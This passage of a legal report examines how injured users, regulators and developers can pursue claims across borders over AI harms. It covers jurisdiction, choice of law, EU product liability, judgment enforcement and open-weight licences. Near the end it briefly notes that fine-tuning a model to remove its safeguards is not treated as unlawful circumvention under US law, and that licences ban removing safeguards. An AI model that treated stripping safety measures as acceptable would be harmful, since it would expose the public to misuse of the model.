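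The bills would probably change less than either side suggests. American courts already refuse to collect foreign fines, so the bills would add only the right to sue the regulator. A company that won damages from Ofcom would have to collect them from a British public body with little property in the United States, and British courts would be very unlikely to help. The threat of a lawsuit might still make some regulators more cautious.

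For AI safety, the bills would matter most to an American developer that publishes weights and does no business in Europe. Larger American companies have property in Europe, and no American law can protect that property from the Commission. The bills are not meant to help Chinese developers. Their effect would also depend heavily on how Congress defined censorship. An order to make a chatbot refuse certain questions might fit the definition, while a demand for test results looks more like ordinary product regulation.

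US trade and visa measures could affect EU regulators more than the bills do. The Commission has to consider European exporters as well as the company it is investigating, and a tariff can cost those exporters far more than a €15 million fine would raise. Officials whom the US government might target also have to decide whether a case is worth losing the ability to travel to the United States.

### What makes a company comply

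Neither Clearview nor 4chan had much that a European or British authority could threaten.

| Factor | Clearview AI in the EU | 4chan in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Local assets | None known | None, by its own account |
| Local staff | None known | None, by its own account |
| Local revenue | It says it has no customers there | It has British visitors, but did not tell Ofcom its revenue |
| Need for market access | Little, since its main customers are American police forces | Its lawyer calls a British block "a price worth paying" |
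| Managers' personal exposure | The Dutch authority has considered holding directors liable; noyb has filed a criminal complaint in Austria | No known charges |

All of the factors were weak in both cases, so the two cases can't show which of them matters most. Companies that did comply are more informative. Reddit, which has an office in London and sells advertising in Britain, withdrew its appeal against a £14.47 million ICO fine over children's data and now has to pay in full (Wraight, 2026, *ICO's £14.47m fine on Reddit becomes final as appeal is withdrawn*). Meta, X and TikTok went to court over Ofcom's demands for data about how they moderate content, and lost (Law360, *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*). Companies with people and money in a country generally contest the regulator's decisions through that country's legal system and accept the result.

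Clearview did change its practices in the United States, its home country, because an Illinois court could enforce orders against it. In 2022 it settled a lawsuit under an Illinois privacy law by agreeing to stop selling its face database to most private companies anywhere in the country.

The local assets used to enforce a fine do not have to belong to the company's main business. In 2024 X closed its Brazilian office and defied orders from Brazil's Supreme Court. The court had banks transfer about $3 million from the accounts of X and Starlink, a satellite internet company also controlled by Elon Musk, and had internet providers block X. Within weeks X appointed a representative in Brazil and paid its remaining fines. Unlike Clearview in Europe, X had a large audience to lose in Brazil.

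The desire for market access does not always lead a company to comply. It compares what it earns in the market with the cost of compliance, and may leave instead. Ofcom (2025) reported that after its first investigations some file-sharing services had improved their protection against child sexual abuse imagery, while other sites had restricted access from Britain. When a company leaves, fewer local people can use the service, which is part of what the regulator wanted, but the regulator gets no money.

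Paying a fine and obeying the law are also separate decisions. In September 2026 a pornography provider introduced age checks as Ofcom (2026) fined it £730,000, including £30,000 for not answering an information request. For a safety regulator, this may be a success even if the company never pays. The same applies if an AI developer refuses to pay but corrects its model.

Managers can be vulnerable to enforcement even when their company isn't, because they travel. French police arrested Pavel Durov, the head of the messaging service Telegram, at an airport near Paris in August 2024. The next month, Telegram announced that it would give authorities the phone numbers and internet addresses of users who broke its rules, in response to valid legal requests. The arrest was probably a reason for the change, although Telegram did not say so. The prospect of action against Clearview's directors has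 had no visible effect so far, perhaps because nobody has arrested or charged them.

The AI Act does not provide for fines or prison sentences for a model provider's managers, so the Commission cannot penalise them itself. A national prosecutor could charge them if a model's failure also involved a crime such as negligent injury. China does not extradite its own citizens, so a Chinese executive would risk arrest mainly when travelling abroad. For a developer that needs investors, conferences and customers in Europe, that risk may be a stronger reason to comply than a €15 million fine.

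## Choosing the court and the law for a claim over cross-border harm

Courts refuse to collect foreign fines but often enforce foreign damages awards, so an injured person can sometimes collect from a company when a regulator cannot. The German user in the running case has to choose a court, find out which country's law that court will apply, and decide which company to sue.

### Suing in Germany

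The EU's Brussels I Regulation, last rewritten in 2012, decides which courts can hear civil claims against defendants based in the EU. A claimant can normally sue a company where it has its registered seat, central administration or main place of business. In a tort claim, the claimant can also sue where the harmful event occurred. Since 1976 the Court of Justice has taken this to mean either the place where the defendant acted or the place where the damage occurred.

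For defendants outside the EU, the Regulation mostly leaves jurisdiction to each country's own rules. German procedural law lets a claimant sue over a tort (a civil wrong, such as carelessly injuring somebody) at the place of the wrong, which German courts take to include the place of the injury. German courts can also hear money claims against foreign defendants with assets in Germany if the dispute has some connection with the country. The user can therefore sue both the Singapore company and the Chinese developer in a German court.

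Brussels I also lets consumers sue at home on a contract with a business that directs its activities to their country, wherever the business is based. In 2010 the Court of Justice held that being able to open the business's website in that country is not enough. It listed better evidence, such as prices in a foreign currency, telephone numbers with an international code and search advertisements aimed at people there. If the Singapore company's terms require users to sue in Singapore, a German consumer can ignore the clause unless they agreed to it after the dispute arose.

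The consumer rule can also cover a negligence claim that is inseparable from the contract. But it does not cover a claim against the developer, with which the user has no contract, or a claim by a bystander who was hurt because the user followed the chatbot's advice. Those claims depend on the German rule about the place of the injury.

### When American courts hear claims from abroad

An American court needs personal jurisdiction, which is a sufficient connection between the defendant and the place where the court sits. A company can face any claim where it is at home, normally the state where it is incorporated and the state where it has its headquarters. A court elsewhere can hear a claim only if the company deliberately aimed its business or conduct at that place and the claim is related to that business or conduct.

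In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a worker in New Jersey injured his hand in a British company's metal-cutting machine. The company sold its machines through an American distributor and was willing to sell anywhere in the country. The US Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts could not hear the claim because the company had not targeted New Jersey. A developer that posts model weights for anyone in the world to download could make the same argument in almost every state.

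The operator of a hosted service has a weaker argument against being sued where its users are, because it usually knows roughly where that is. In 2025 a federal appeals court let a Californian sue Shopify, a Canadian company, in California, even though Shopify treated customers everywhere the same way. Its payment software had allegedly put tracking files on his phone while the phone was in the state.

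Some services try to settle the question in their terms of use. American courts generally enforce a clause that names a court, even against consumers, but only if the user really agreed to it. In *Skaggs v. X.AI*, a federal judge in California refused to enforce a clause in the terms of xAI's chatbot, Grok, that would have moved a privacy claim to Texas. She found that the user "lacked reasonably conspicuous notice" of the clause, PPC Land reports.

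Under the doctrine of *forum non conveniens*, a court with jurisdiction can still dismiss a case because a foreign court is much better placed to hear it. The leading case, *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), arose from a plane crash in Scotland that killed Scottish passengers. Their families' representative sued the American manufacturers in the United States, and the Supreme Court allowed the dismissal. It gave less weight to a foreign claimant's choice of an American court, and held that lower compensation abroad is normally no reason to keep a case unless the foreign remedy is so poor that it is no remedy at all.

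A company sued in its home courts may still get the claim dismissed or paused. In 2017 a California appeals court told a trial judge to reconsider his refusal to dismiss or pause a British Columbia cyclist's claim against a Californian maker of bicycle parts, according to *Fox Factory, Inc. v. Superior Court* on Justia. A San Francisco judge paused a large number of claims against Uber, a local company, over alleged assaults by drivers in other states, according to an opinion on the California Courts website.

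An American lawsuit is a poor option for the German user. Neither company is at home in the United States, and the injury happened in Germany. The developer uploaded the files to an American repository, but that connection is probably too slight for an American court to hear a claim about what a Singapore company later did with them.

### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

The most important current test of these rules is the litigation over a hosted service, ChatGPT. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had closed her account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence but had not told the police, and she opened another. The claimants say two employees who reviewed the account had recommended contacting the Canadian authorities.

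The mother of a 12-year-old badly wounded in the Tumbler Ridge shooting first sued OpenAI in the Supreme Court of British Columbia (CBC News, *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting victim suing OpenAI*). In April the victims' lawyers filed seven lawsuits in California, giving Canada's limits on damages as one reason (CP24, 2026). Canadian courts cap awards for pain and suffering, and have never awarded more than $1.5 million in punitive damages. In British Columbia, a murdered child's estate cannot claim any damages from OpenAI. Thirty more complaints followed in September (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*), and the province then sued in California too.

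OpenAI wants to defend the Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits in Canada. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) quotes its argument that the shooting raises questions about British Columbia's police, mental-health treatment, gun laws and schools. *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (MLex, 2026) explains that a California court cannot summon the witnesses on those subjects. The victims replied in November that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California. They added that under British Columbia's wrongful-death rules, some families could recover little more than funeral costs.

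The funeral-costs argument seems designed to fit the exception in *Piper*, since a remedy that covers only a funeral is close to no remedy. The victims also have a better case for staying in California than the cyclist had, because they are complaining about a decision by OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI's strongest point is the missing witnesses, since it may want to argue that other institutions could have prevented the attack. If the judge sends the cases to Canada, she can first require OpenAI to accept the Canadian courts' jurisdiction.

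On 18 November OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the court to dismiss all 41 lawsuits for other reasons as well. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports their arguments that the US Constitution protects conversations with chatbots as speech and that they had no duty to warn anybody. One claimant relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten.

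The judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, has not publicly decided where the cases should be heard. On 3 December she ordered the release of most of the chat logs, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She allowed redactions for advice on making weapons and explosives. OpenAI had relied partly on British Columbia's privacy law, but the province opposed secrecy.

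### Canadian courts and OpenAI

When Canadian news publishers sued OpenAI in Ontario for copying their articles to train its models, OpenAI took the opposite position and argued that the case belonged in the United States. In 2025 the Ontario Superior Court kept six OpenAI companies in the case and released four others, as Sookman (2025), a Canadian lawyer, recounts. The Court of Appeal dismissed OpenAI's appeal on 13 November 2026, according to The Canadian Press' *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026).

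An Ontario court can presume that it has jurisdiction if the defendant lives or does business in the province, committed a tort there or made a relevant contract there. The defendant can then try to show that the connection is too weak. The Superior Court found that OpenAI did business in Ontario through its web crawler, its advertising and its services to local users, although all of this happened online. Sookman objects that the court overlooked two later Supreme Court of Canada decisions that he reads as requiring a physical presence. The appeal decision makes that objection less useful to other AI companies, at least in Ontario.

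The ruling settled that the court may hear the case, but not whether Canada's copyright law covers copying done outside Canada, which can decide the outcome. On 24 November 2026, Canada's Federal Court threw out four authors' class action against Meta because Meta had copied the books and trained its Llama model in the United States, according to Entangled Text's *Canadian court strikes authors' Meta AI lawsuit* (2026). Similar cases continue in British Columbia and Quebec.

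Someone with a physical injury is less exposed to this problem, because the harm happened in their own country. The location matters a good deal. In July 2025 the Supreme Court of Canada announced that Ontario courts could not hear a Canadian traveller's claim against foreign companies over an injury abroad (*Judgment on appeal*, 2025).

### Which country's law applies

A German court that accepts the user's claim may have to apply another country's law. The EU's Rome II Regulation determines which law governs most non-contractual claims, and this can be the law of a country outside the EU. Under the general rule in Article 4, the law of the country where the damage occurs applies, wherever the defendant acted. The difficulty of saying where a company trains its model, which Svantesson described, therefore matters little here.

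Article 5 has a separate sequence for damage caused by a product. A court would take the steps in this order:

1. If the parties have validly agreed on a law, that law applies. A consumer can make such an agreement only after the injury.
2. If the injured person and the defendant have their habitual residence in the same country, its law applies. A company's residence is its central administration.
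3. Otherwise, the law of the injured person's country of residence applies, if the product was marketed there.
4. If it was not, the law of the country where the person acquired the product applies, if the product was marketed there.
5. If that fails too, the law of the country where the damage occurred applies, again only if the product was marketed there.
6. If the defendant could not reasonably foresee the marketing of the product, or one of the same type, in the country selected under steps 3 to 5, the law of the defendant's own country applies.
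7. If the case is manifestly more closely connected with another country, the court applies that country's law.

The two articles can select different laws when someone is injured abroad. Suppose a German on holiday in Spain follows a chatbot's advice and gets hurt. Article 4 selects Spanish law, while Article 5 selects German law if the product was marketed in Germany. Rome II does not define "product", so it is uncertain whether a chatbot falls under Article 5. In the running case, the user lives in Germany and the injury happened there, so both articles select German law if the product was marketed in Germany.

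Even if German law governs the claim, Article 17 requires the court to take account, as far as appropriate, of the safety and conduct rules in force where the defendant acted. The Chinese developer could cite its compliance with Chinese rules as evidence that it took care, but the court need not accept this as a defence.

### Are public weights "marketed" in Germany?

The Singapore company sells its service to Germans, so it has clearly marketed a product in Germany. It is harder to say whether the developer has, because it only uploaded files to an American website. The 'placing on the market' test in the AI Act raises the same difficulty, but here a different judge would decide the question under a different law.

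The language versions of Rome II are equally authoritative but differ slightly. The English "marketed" and the French *commercialisé* suggest trade. The German *in Verkehr gebracht* means roughly "put into circulation", which fits a free download well. A court that took the narrower reading could borrow the test from the consumer cases and require signs that the developer wanted German users, such as documentation in German or paid services for German customers.

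Article 5 does not specify who has to do the marketing, so the developer's own behaviour may not be decisive. The exception for unforeseeable marketing would make little sense if only the defendant's own sales counted, since a company can foresee those. The user can therefore argue that the Singapore company marketed the developer's model in Germany as part of its service. The developer would reply that fine-tuning had turned the model into a different product, but that is difficult to argue after so little extra training, unless the fine-tuning removed safeguards.

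Foreseeability also favours the user. A developer that lets anybody build on its model and sell the result should expect sales in Germany, the EU's largest economy. It would have a better argument that it could not foresee the sale if it had blocked German downloads and its licence had forbidden use in the EU. If a court accepted that argument, Chinese law would govern the claim against the developer. China also holds manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, so the user would still have a claim, but could not rely on the EU's new rules on evidence.

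Rome II has no express rule for a product that was not marketed in any of the three countries. Some scholars would apply the general rule in Article 4, which leads back to German law, and others the law of the defendant's country.

Some EU countries, including France, Spain and the Netherlands, apply the 1973 Hague Convention on product liability instead of Rome II, which leaves earlier treaties in place. Under the Convention, courts look for a country with two connections to the case. They apply the law of the place of injury if the injured person also lives there, the defendant has its main place of business there, or the injured person acquired the product there. A user who lives in France and is hurt there would therefore get French law, without having to show that anyone marketed the product there.

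The Convention also has an exception for defendants who could not have foreseen that the product would arrive "through commercial channels". An open-weight developer in a French court could argue that a free download is not a commercial channel. The argument would fail if a company had sold a service in France built on the model and the developer could have foreseen this. The Convention does not apply between an injured person and the company that supplied the product to them, so a French user's claim against the Singapore company would still come under Rome II.

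### Who is liable under the new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive holds manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Unlike the AI Act, it does not specify which foreign companies it binds, so it helps the user only if Rome II selects the law of an EU country, which must have adopted the directive into national law.

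The directive replaces one from 1985, under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. The new text expressly includes software, and its recitals include AI systems that people use over the internet. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. Several parties may be liable:

| Possible defendant | Why it may be liable | Main difficulty for the user |
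|---|---|---|
| The Singapore company | It manufactured the system it sells | Its assets are abroad |
| The Chinese developer | Its model is a component of the system | The user must show that the model itself was defective and made the system defective |
| An EU importer | It brought a foreign product to the EU market | A service sold directly over the internet may have no importer |
| A foreign manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU | It stands in for a manufacturer that is hard to sue | The manufacturer may never have appointed one |

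The Commission cannot fine a model provider's authorised representative, but an injured person may be able to claim damages from it. The Product Liability Directive defines an authorised representative as anyone in the EU whom a manufacturer has authorised in writing to perform specified tasks, which appears to include a representative under the AI Act. If courts agree, the injured person could sue a solvent firm in Europe without help from Singapore or China. Representatives would then presumably charge developers of risky models more, or refuse to work for them.

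The directive also makes it easier to get evidence from abroad. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective, so a Chinese developer that ignored the order would probably lose the case. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, so a regulator's finding against a developer can help a later claimant.

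Free and open-source software is exempt if its maker develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity. Suppose a university publishes a model for free and a German firm builds it into a medical app. A patient harmed by the app can sue the firm but not the university, even if the defect was in the university's model. A company that publishes weights to attract customers would struggle to deny that this is commercial activity. It would have the same difficulty under the AI Act.

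In a case like this one, where the user followed a chatbot's answer, the company could also argue that the answer was information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction, but the Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. The Singapore company would compare its chatbot to the newspaper, though no court has settled whether that comparison holds. The user could answer that the defect was in the software that produced the advice, and that a navigation system can cause harm even though it only gives directions.

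The old rules still apply to any version of the Singapore service that was on sale before 9 December 2026. The user would then probably rely mainly on Germany's ordinary negligence law. Since 1968, German courts have required a manufacturer to prove that it was not careless once the claimant has shown that a defective product caused the injury. This helps the user, who must still prove the defect without the new presumptions.

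### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Axel Voss, who was guiding the proposal through the European Parliament, called this a strategic mistake.

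Critics point out that the Product Liability Directive does not cover somebody who lost a job because of a discriminatory AI system, since that person has suffered no injury or property damage. A small business that loses money cannot use the directive at all, and neither can a person who wants to sue a hospital or employer that used an AI system carelessly but did not make it. All of them depend on national laws, which differ between EU countries. For a physical injury like the German user's, the loss of the other directive matters less, because the Product Liability Directive contains most of the same help with evidence.

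### Collecting a German judgment abroad

A German judgment is enforceable throughout the EU without a special procedure, even against a company from outside the EU. The user should therefore look first for assets the company holds there. If there are none, enforcement depends on the law of the country where the company keeps its money.

| Country | What its courts require | Likely result for the user |
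|---|---|---|
| Singapore | The company was present in Germany or accepted the German court's jurisdiction | No enforcement if the company stayed away; probably enforcement if it defended the case on its merits |
| United States | Under most states' laws, fair proceedings and a German court with jurisdiction by standards that Americans accept | Enforcement of ordinary compensation is likely against a company that sold to Germans, less certain against one that only uploaded weights |
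| China | A treaty or reciprocity, proper service, and a suitable connection between the German court and the dispute | Possible but uncertain |

The Singapore company therefore has good reason to ignore the German claim if it has no assets in Europe. The user would win by default, but the judgment would be of little use in Singapore. If the company instead fought the case in Germany and lost, a Singapore court would probably enforce the judgment.

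China has no treaty with Germany on civil judgments. But courts in Wuhan in 2013 and Beijing in 2023 recognised German insolvency decisions, and since 2022 Chinese judges have interpreted the reciprocity requirement more generously. An injury to a German in Germany looks like a suitable connection between the dispute and the German court. The user would still be asking a Chinese court to be among the first to enforce a foreign judgment over harm from an AI model.

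The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention was meant to make this more predictable. It has bound the EU since 2023 and Britain since 2025, but the United States has signed without ratifying it, and China and Singapore have not joined. Even if all three became members, the Convention might not help the German user. For physical injuries, it requires members to enforce another member's judgment only if the act that directly caused the harm took place in the country whose court issued it. The user was injured in Germany, but the companies trained, modified and ran the model elsewhere.

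The user could try to avoid this by suing the Singapore company for breach of contract, because the Convention separately covers judgments from the country where a party had to perform the contract. It also covers judgments against a defendant that argued its case without contesting jurisdiction. It does not cover privacy claims. Members may enforce more judgments than the Convention requires.

Suing the Singapore company in Singapore is probably the surest way to get money from it, because the judgment would not need recognition there. Singapore courts traditionally require that the conduct be wrongful under both Singapore law and the law of the place where the tort occurred, though they can make exceptions and apply German law alone. The user would have to pay foreign lawyers and, if the claim failed, might also have to pay the company's costs. Those expenses alone may make a claim for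 a minor injury not worth bringing. A severely injured user could sue the company in Singapore and sue any defendant with European assets, such as the developer's representative, in Germany.

### Defendants who hide

Choosing a court and a law presupposes a defendant with a known name and address. "Nudify" services, which use AI to turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, often have neither. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such websites in a California court. Some defendants were unknown, and those named included companies in Britain and Estonia. By June 2025, ten of the sites had gone offline or become inaccessible in California, and one American defendant had agreed to pay $100,000.

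In October 2025 a teenager in New Jersey sued the company behind ClothOff, another nudify service, in a New Jersey federal court. The company is registered in the British Virgin Islands, and her lawyers believe its operators are in Belarus. Three months later the lawyers were still trying to deliver the court papers. Meta, by contrast, sued Joy Timeline, the company behind the CrushAI apps, in Hong Kong, where Joy Timeline is based. It filed that suit in June 2025 to stop the company from advertising on Facebook and Instagram.

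Rome II would not help a German victim of such a service, because it excludes claims over privacy and personality rights. Germany's own rules let the victim choose the law of the place where the harm occurred. The choice of law is therefore fairly easy, and the main difficulty is finding the operators.

No damages suit over the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face appears to be public. A suit between Hugging Face and OpenAI would be comparatively simple, because both are American companies and a US court could enforce its own judgment.

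### Whether AI needs its own rules

In October 2020 the European Parliament proposed a law on AI liability that would have applied whenever an AI system caused harm on EU territory, whatever law Rome II would have selected. Jan von Hein, a German scholar of conflict of laws, thought this was a step backwards because it would have replaced Rome II's compromise between injured people and producers with a simpler, one-sided rule.

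Other scholars want new liability rules more than a new way of choosing between countries' laws. Philipp Hacker, in a 2024 study for the Parliament, recommended a directly applicable EU regulation covering software in general. Andrea Bertolini, in a 2025 study for the Parliament, proposed making a single operator liable for harm from high-risk AI without proof of fault. This would spare claimants much of the work of identifying whose part of a system failed. It would also mean that courts applied the same liability rules whichever EU country's law Rome II selected.

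Von Hein's objection is persuasive for physical injuries, where the existing rules usually select the law of the country in which the victim lives and was hurt. The rules work less well for open weights because they depend heavily on the word "marketed", which legislators chose with physical goods in mind. A short amendment could specify whether a free public download counts. None of these proposals would make a court in Singapore or China enforce the resulting judgment, because only those countries' own laws or a treaty can do that.

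## Enforcing an open-weight licence in a foreign court

An injured user can sue under laws that protect everyone. A developer that publishes its weights may also be able to sue someone who misuses them, based on the licence, which permits others to use the model under set conditions. Developers present these conditions as a safeguard. When a US agency asked about the risks of open models in 2024, Meta answered that its use policy for Llama 2 prohibited certain high-risk uses. Henderson and Lemley recount this answer in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), but they knew of no developer that had sued to enforce such a prohibition, even where the misuse was obvious.

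### What the licences contain

Some developers release their models under the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence, which are standard licences written for ordinary software. Both let anyone use the model for any purpose, provided that copies keep the licence text and copyright notices. They contain no safety terms, so the developer has none to enforce in any court.

Other developers write their own licences. In the table, the Llama 4 entries are based on Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* and *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), and the Kimi K3 entries are based on the licence published with Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*.

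| Model | Governing law and court | Limits on use | Excluded places | What happens after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (2025), under MIT; Alibaba's Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 (2025), under Apache 2.0 | None named | None | None | No special clause |
| Meta's Llama 4 (2025) | California law and courts | Long list of banned uses, including weapons, malware and removing safeguards | No rights in multimodal models for people and companies based in the EU | Meta may end the licence; the user must then delete the model |
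| Moonshot's Kimi K3 (2026) | None named | Obey applicable law; large hosting businesses need a separate agreement | None | No special clause |
| DeepSeek V3, first release (2024) | Chinese law; courts where DeepSeek is based | List of banned uses, including all military use | None | DeepSeek may restrict the use |
| Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B (2024) | Chinese law; Hangzhou courts | Obey applicable law; products with over 100 million monthly users need a separate licence | None | Alibaba may end the licence; the user must then delete the model |
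| Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B (2025) | Hong Kong law and courts | List of banned uses, including military use | EU, UK and South Korea | Tencent may end the licence; the user must then delete the model |
| Mistral Large 2 (2024), research version | French law; Paris courts | Non-commercial research only | None | Mistral may end the licence; the user must then delete the model |

Lists of banned uses became common in AI through Responsible AI Licenses. *Stronger Together* (Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues, 2023) describes these licences as a reaction to possible misuse of open models. DeepSeek's first V3 licence included such a list. The company dropped it when it switched to the MIT licence a few months later, so the holder of a newer and more capable DeepSeek model has fewer obligations to the company.

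Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 is mainly about money. A company that sells access to models must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if its group earns more than $20 million in a year. Very large products must display the model's name. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, notes that the licence for the previous version, Kimi K2, had only the display rule. Duan (2025), in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, complained that the K2 licence did not define "derivative works". The K3 licence does not define the term either, so it is unclear whether Moonshot could demand anything from a company that used K3's answers to train another model.

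Developers keep changing their terms, so an enforcer has to find the licence for the exact version somebody used. In October 2026 Meta released Muse Spark Open under a new Muse Model License instead of a Llama licence (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*). The following month Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). As in the running case, the developer is Chinese and the repository is American.

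The two territorial exclusions in the table differ in scope. Meta refuses to license Llama 4's multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) to EU companies, but expressly allows people in the EU to use products that contain them. A Singapore company could therefore sell Germans a service built on Llama 4. Tencent forbids any use of its Hunyuan model, or of the model's outputs, in the excluded places, so selling Germans the same service built on Hunyuan would breach the licence. Such exclusions can affect who counts as the model's provider under the EU AI Act.

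### Contract and copyright

A developer could sue for breach of contract or for infringement of copyright, and the two claims have different reach.

A contract binds only those who accepted it, but it lets the developer choose the law and the court in advance. Courts in most countries respect such choices in contracts between businesses. If a licence names no law, as with Kimi K3, the court has to decide which law applies. An EU court would normally apply the law of the country where the licensor is based, which for Moonshot is China. A Singapore court would look for the law with the closest connection to the contract.

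Copyright binds everyone, including people who never saw the licence. But it consists of separate national rights, so a developer relies on the copyright law of the country where it says the copying happened, such as Singapore or Germany. Under Rome II, the parties cannot agree on a different law for an infringement claim. If the licence has a clause choosing California law, a court will therefore interpret the licence under that law, but will apply German law to decide whether a German copyright exists.

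The developer first has to prove that the user accepted the contract. Under Meta's *LLAMA 3.1 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2024), a person accepts by clicking a button or by using any part of the model. Henderson and Lemley explain that American courts generally enforce terms that a user clicked to accept, but not terms that are only posted on a website. On Hugging Face, people must request access to Llama and agree to the licence before downloading it, so Meta has a record of who accepted. A developer that lets anyone download the files without an account has no such record and would have to argue that using the model amounted to consent.

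A licence's choice of court can make a judgment harder to enforce abroad. A German company that accepts the Llama 3.1 licence contracts with Meta's Irish subsidiary, but the licence sends every dispute to California. The subsidiary would have to win there and then ask a German court to recognise the American judgment. Members of the 2005 Hague Convention on Choice of Court Agreements enforce each other's judgments when two businesses have chosen the court exclusively. The EU, Britain and Singapore are members, but China and the United States have signed the convention without ratifying it. A Singapore court would therefore be a better choice than a Californian one for a developer that expects to enforce its licence in Europe. The Chinese developer MiniMax has chosen Singapore law for one of its model licences.

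Arbitration is another option. More than 170 countries, including all those in the running case, belong to a 1958 convention under which their courts enforce foreign arbitration awards. A Chinese developer whose licence included an arbitration clause could collect on an award against a Singapore company far more predictably than on most court judgments. But the clause would bind only those who had agreed to it.

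### Whether copyright protects weights

The computer scientist Henderson and the law professor Lemley think US copyright law probably doesn't protect model weights.

Authorship may be an obstacle to enforcing an open-weight licence through copyright. US copyright law requires a human author, and the US Copyright Office has refused to register images that a machine produced from a person's instructions. It compares that person to a customer who describes a picture to an artist, since the artist decides how to draw it. Henderson and Lemley argue that a model's developer is in the customer's position, because its staff choose the data and the training method but an automatic process sets the model's billions of numbers.

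The other is that a model's weights are a procedure for turning an input into an output, and copyright protects expression, not procedures or methods of operation.

Courts protect object code, the ones and zeros in which companies distribute ordinary programs, even though no human can read it. One could argue that weights deserve the same protection, since anyone who downloads them also makes an exact copy. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights in any form.

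They also consider whether a developer could claim the weights as a compilation of its training data. They doubt it, because a developer that takes nearly everything available on the internet has made little creative selection, and the finished model does not normally resemble the data. A developer would also be reluctant to make this argument, because authors and newspapers are suing AI companies on the theory that models contain copies of their work, and they would quote the argument against it.

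The software that runs the model is a better candidate for copyright than the weights, since people write it. But it is little help in enforcing a licence, because a user can switch to one of the many free programs that run the same weights.

The argument that weights have no author is persuasive for pre-training, because nobody decides what value any weight should have. It is less certain for later training, in which staff may write thousands of example answers by hand to give the model a particular manner. Even then, the staff wrote the examples rather than the weights, and the developer would have to show that the weights reproduce their work.

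The answer will vary by country. Henderson and Lemley cite scholars who raise similar doubts about Canadian and EU law. Singapore's highest court held in 2011 that a work needs a human author. Britain's copyright statute, unusually, protects some computer-generated works that have no human author, and treats the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author. The Beijing Internet Court held in 2023 that a man owned the copyright in an AI-generated picture because of the choices he made in his instructions. A Chinese developer might therefore have copyright at home but not in Singapore.

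The EU also gives people who invest heavily in a database a special right over it, even if the database isn't creative. This right probably doesn't cover model weights, because it protects collections of independent items that a user can look up one by one, and a single weight means nothing without the rest. Chinese and American developers could not claim the right anyway, since only people and companies from the EU can.

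### Someone who got the weights from another user

Suppose a developer licenses its weights to one user, who uploads a copy to another website, where a second user downloads it. If copyright protects the weights, the second user needs permission, which only the licence provides. If copyright does not protect them, the second user needs no permission, and to enforce the licence the developer must show that the second user agreed to it as a contract.

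A developer would find it difficult to enforce an open-weight licence against someone who got the model from another user. Henderson and Lemley note that people regularly re-upload other companies' models under different licences. Even if the copy comes with the right licence, that licence might not bind the person who downloads it unless a court accepts that using the model is enough to agree to the terms. The first user may have done nothing wrong by sharing the model, because open-weight licences normally allow it. If the licence required the first user to pass on its terms and they did not, the developer could sue them for that breach, but they may be an individual with no money, and the second user could keep the model.

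A few other claims remain:

- The developer can object if the second user sells a product under the model's name without permission, since trademark law protects the name. The second user can avoid this by renaming the product.
- A developer might accuse the second user of encouraging the first to break the licence, if the second user knew its terms and arranged the breach.
- In China, unfair competition law may protect a developer's investment. In March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court held that a company had competed unfairly by taking the structure and parameters of a model that Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, used to turn faces into cartoons. Douyin had not released that model for others to use, so a developer that gave its weights away would have a weaker claim.

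The US ban on breaking digital locks is unlikely to help against someone who removes a model's safeguards. The Copyright Office has concluded that getting around these safeguards, including by fine-tuning, is not the kind of circumvention the law prohibits.

This uncertainty also affects companies that want to comply. In *Unlocking the Weights*, Cooley advises businesses to trace the licensing history of any model they obtained through an intermediary, especially a modified model.

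### How courts have enforced open-source licences

The closest precedents are cases about open-source software licences, which courts have been hearing for two decades. In the cases below, the defendant had used free software without doing something the licence required in return, such as crediting the software's authors or providing a copy of the source code.

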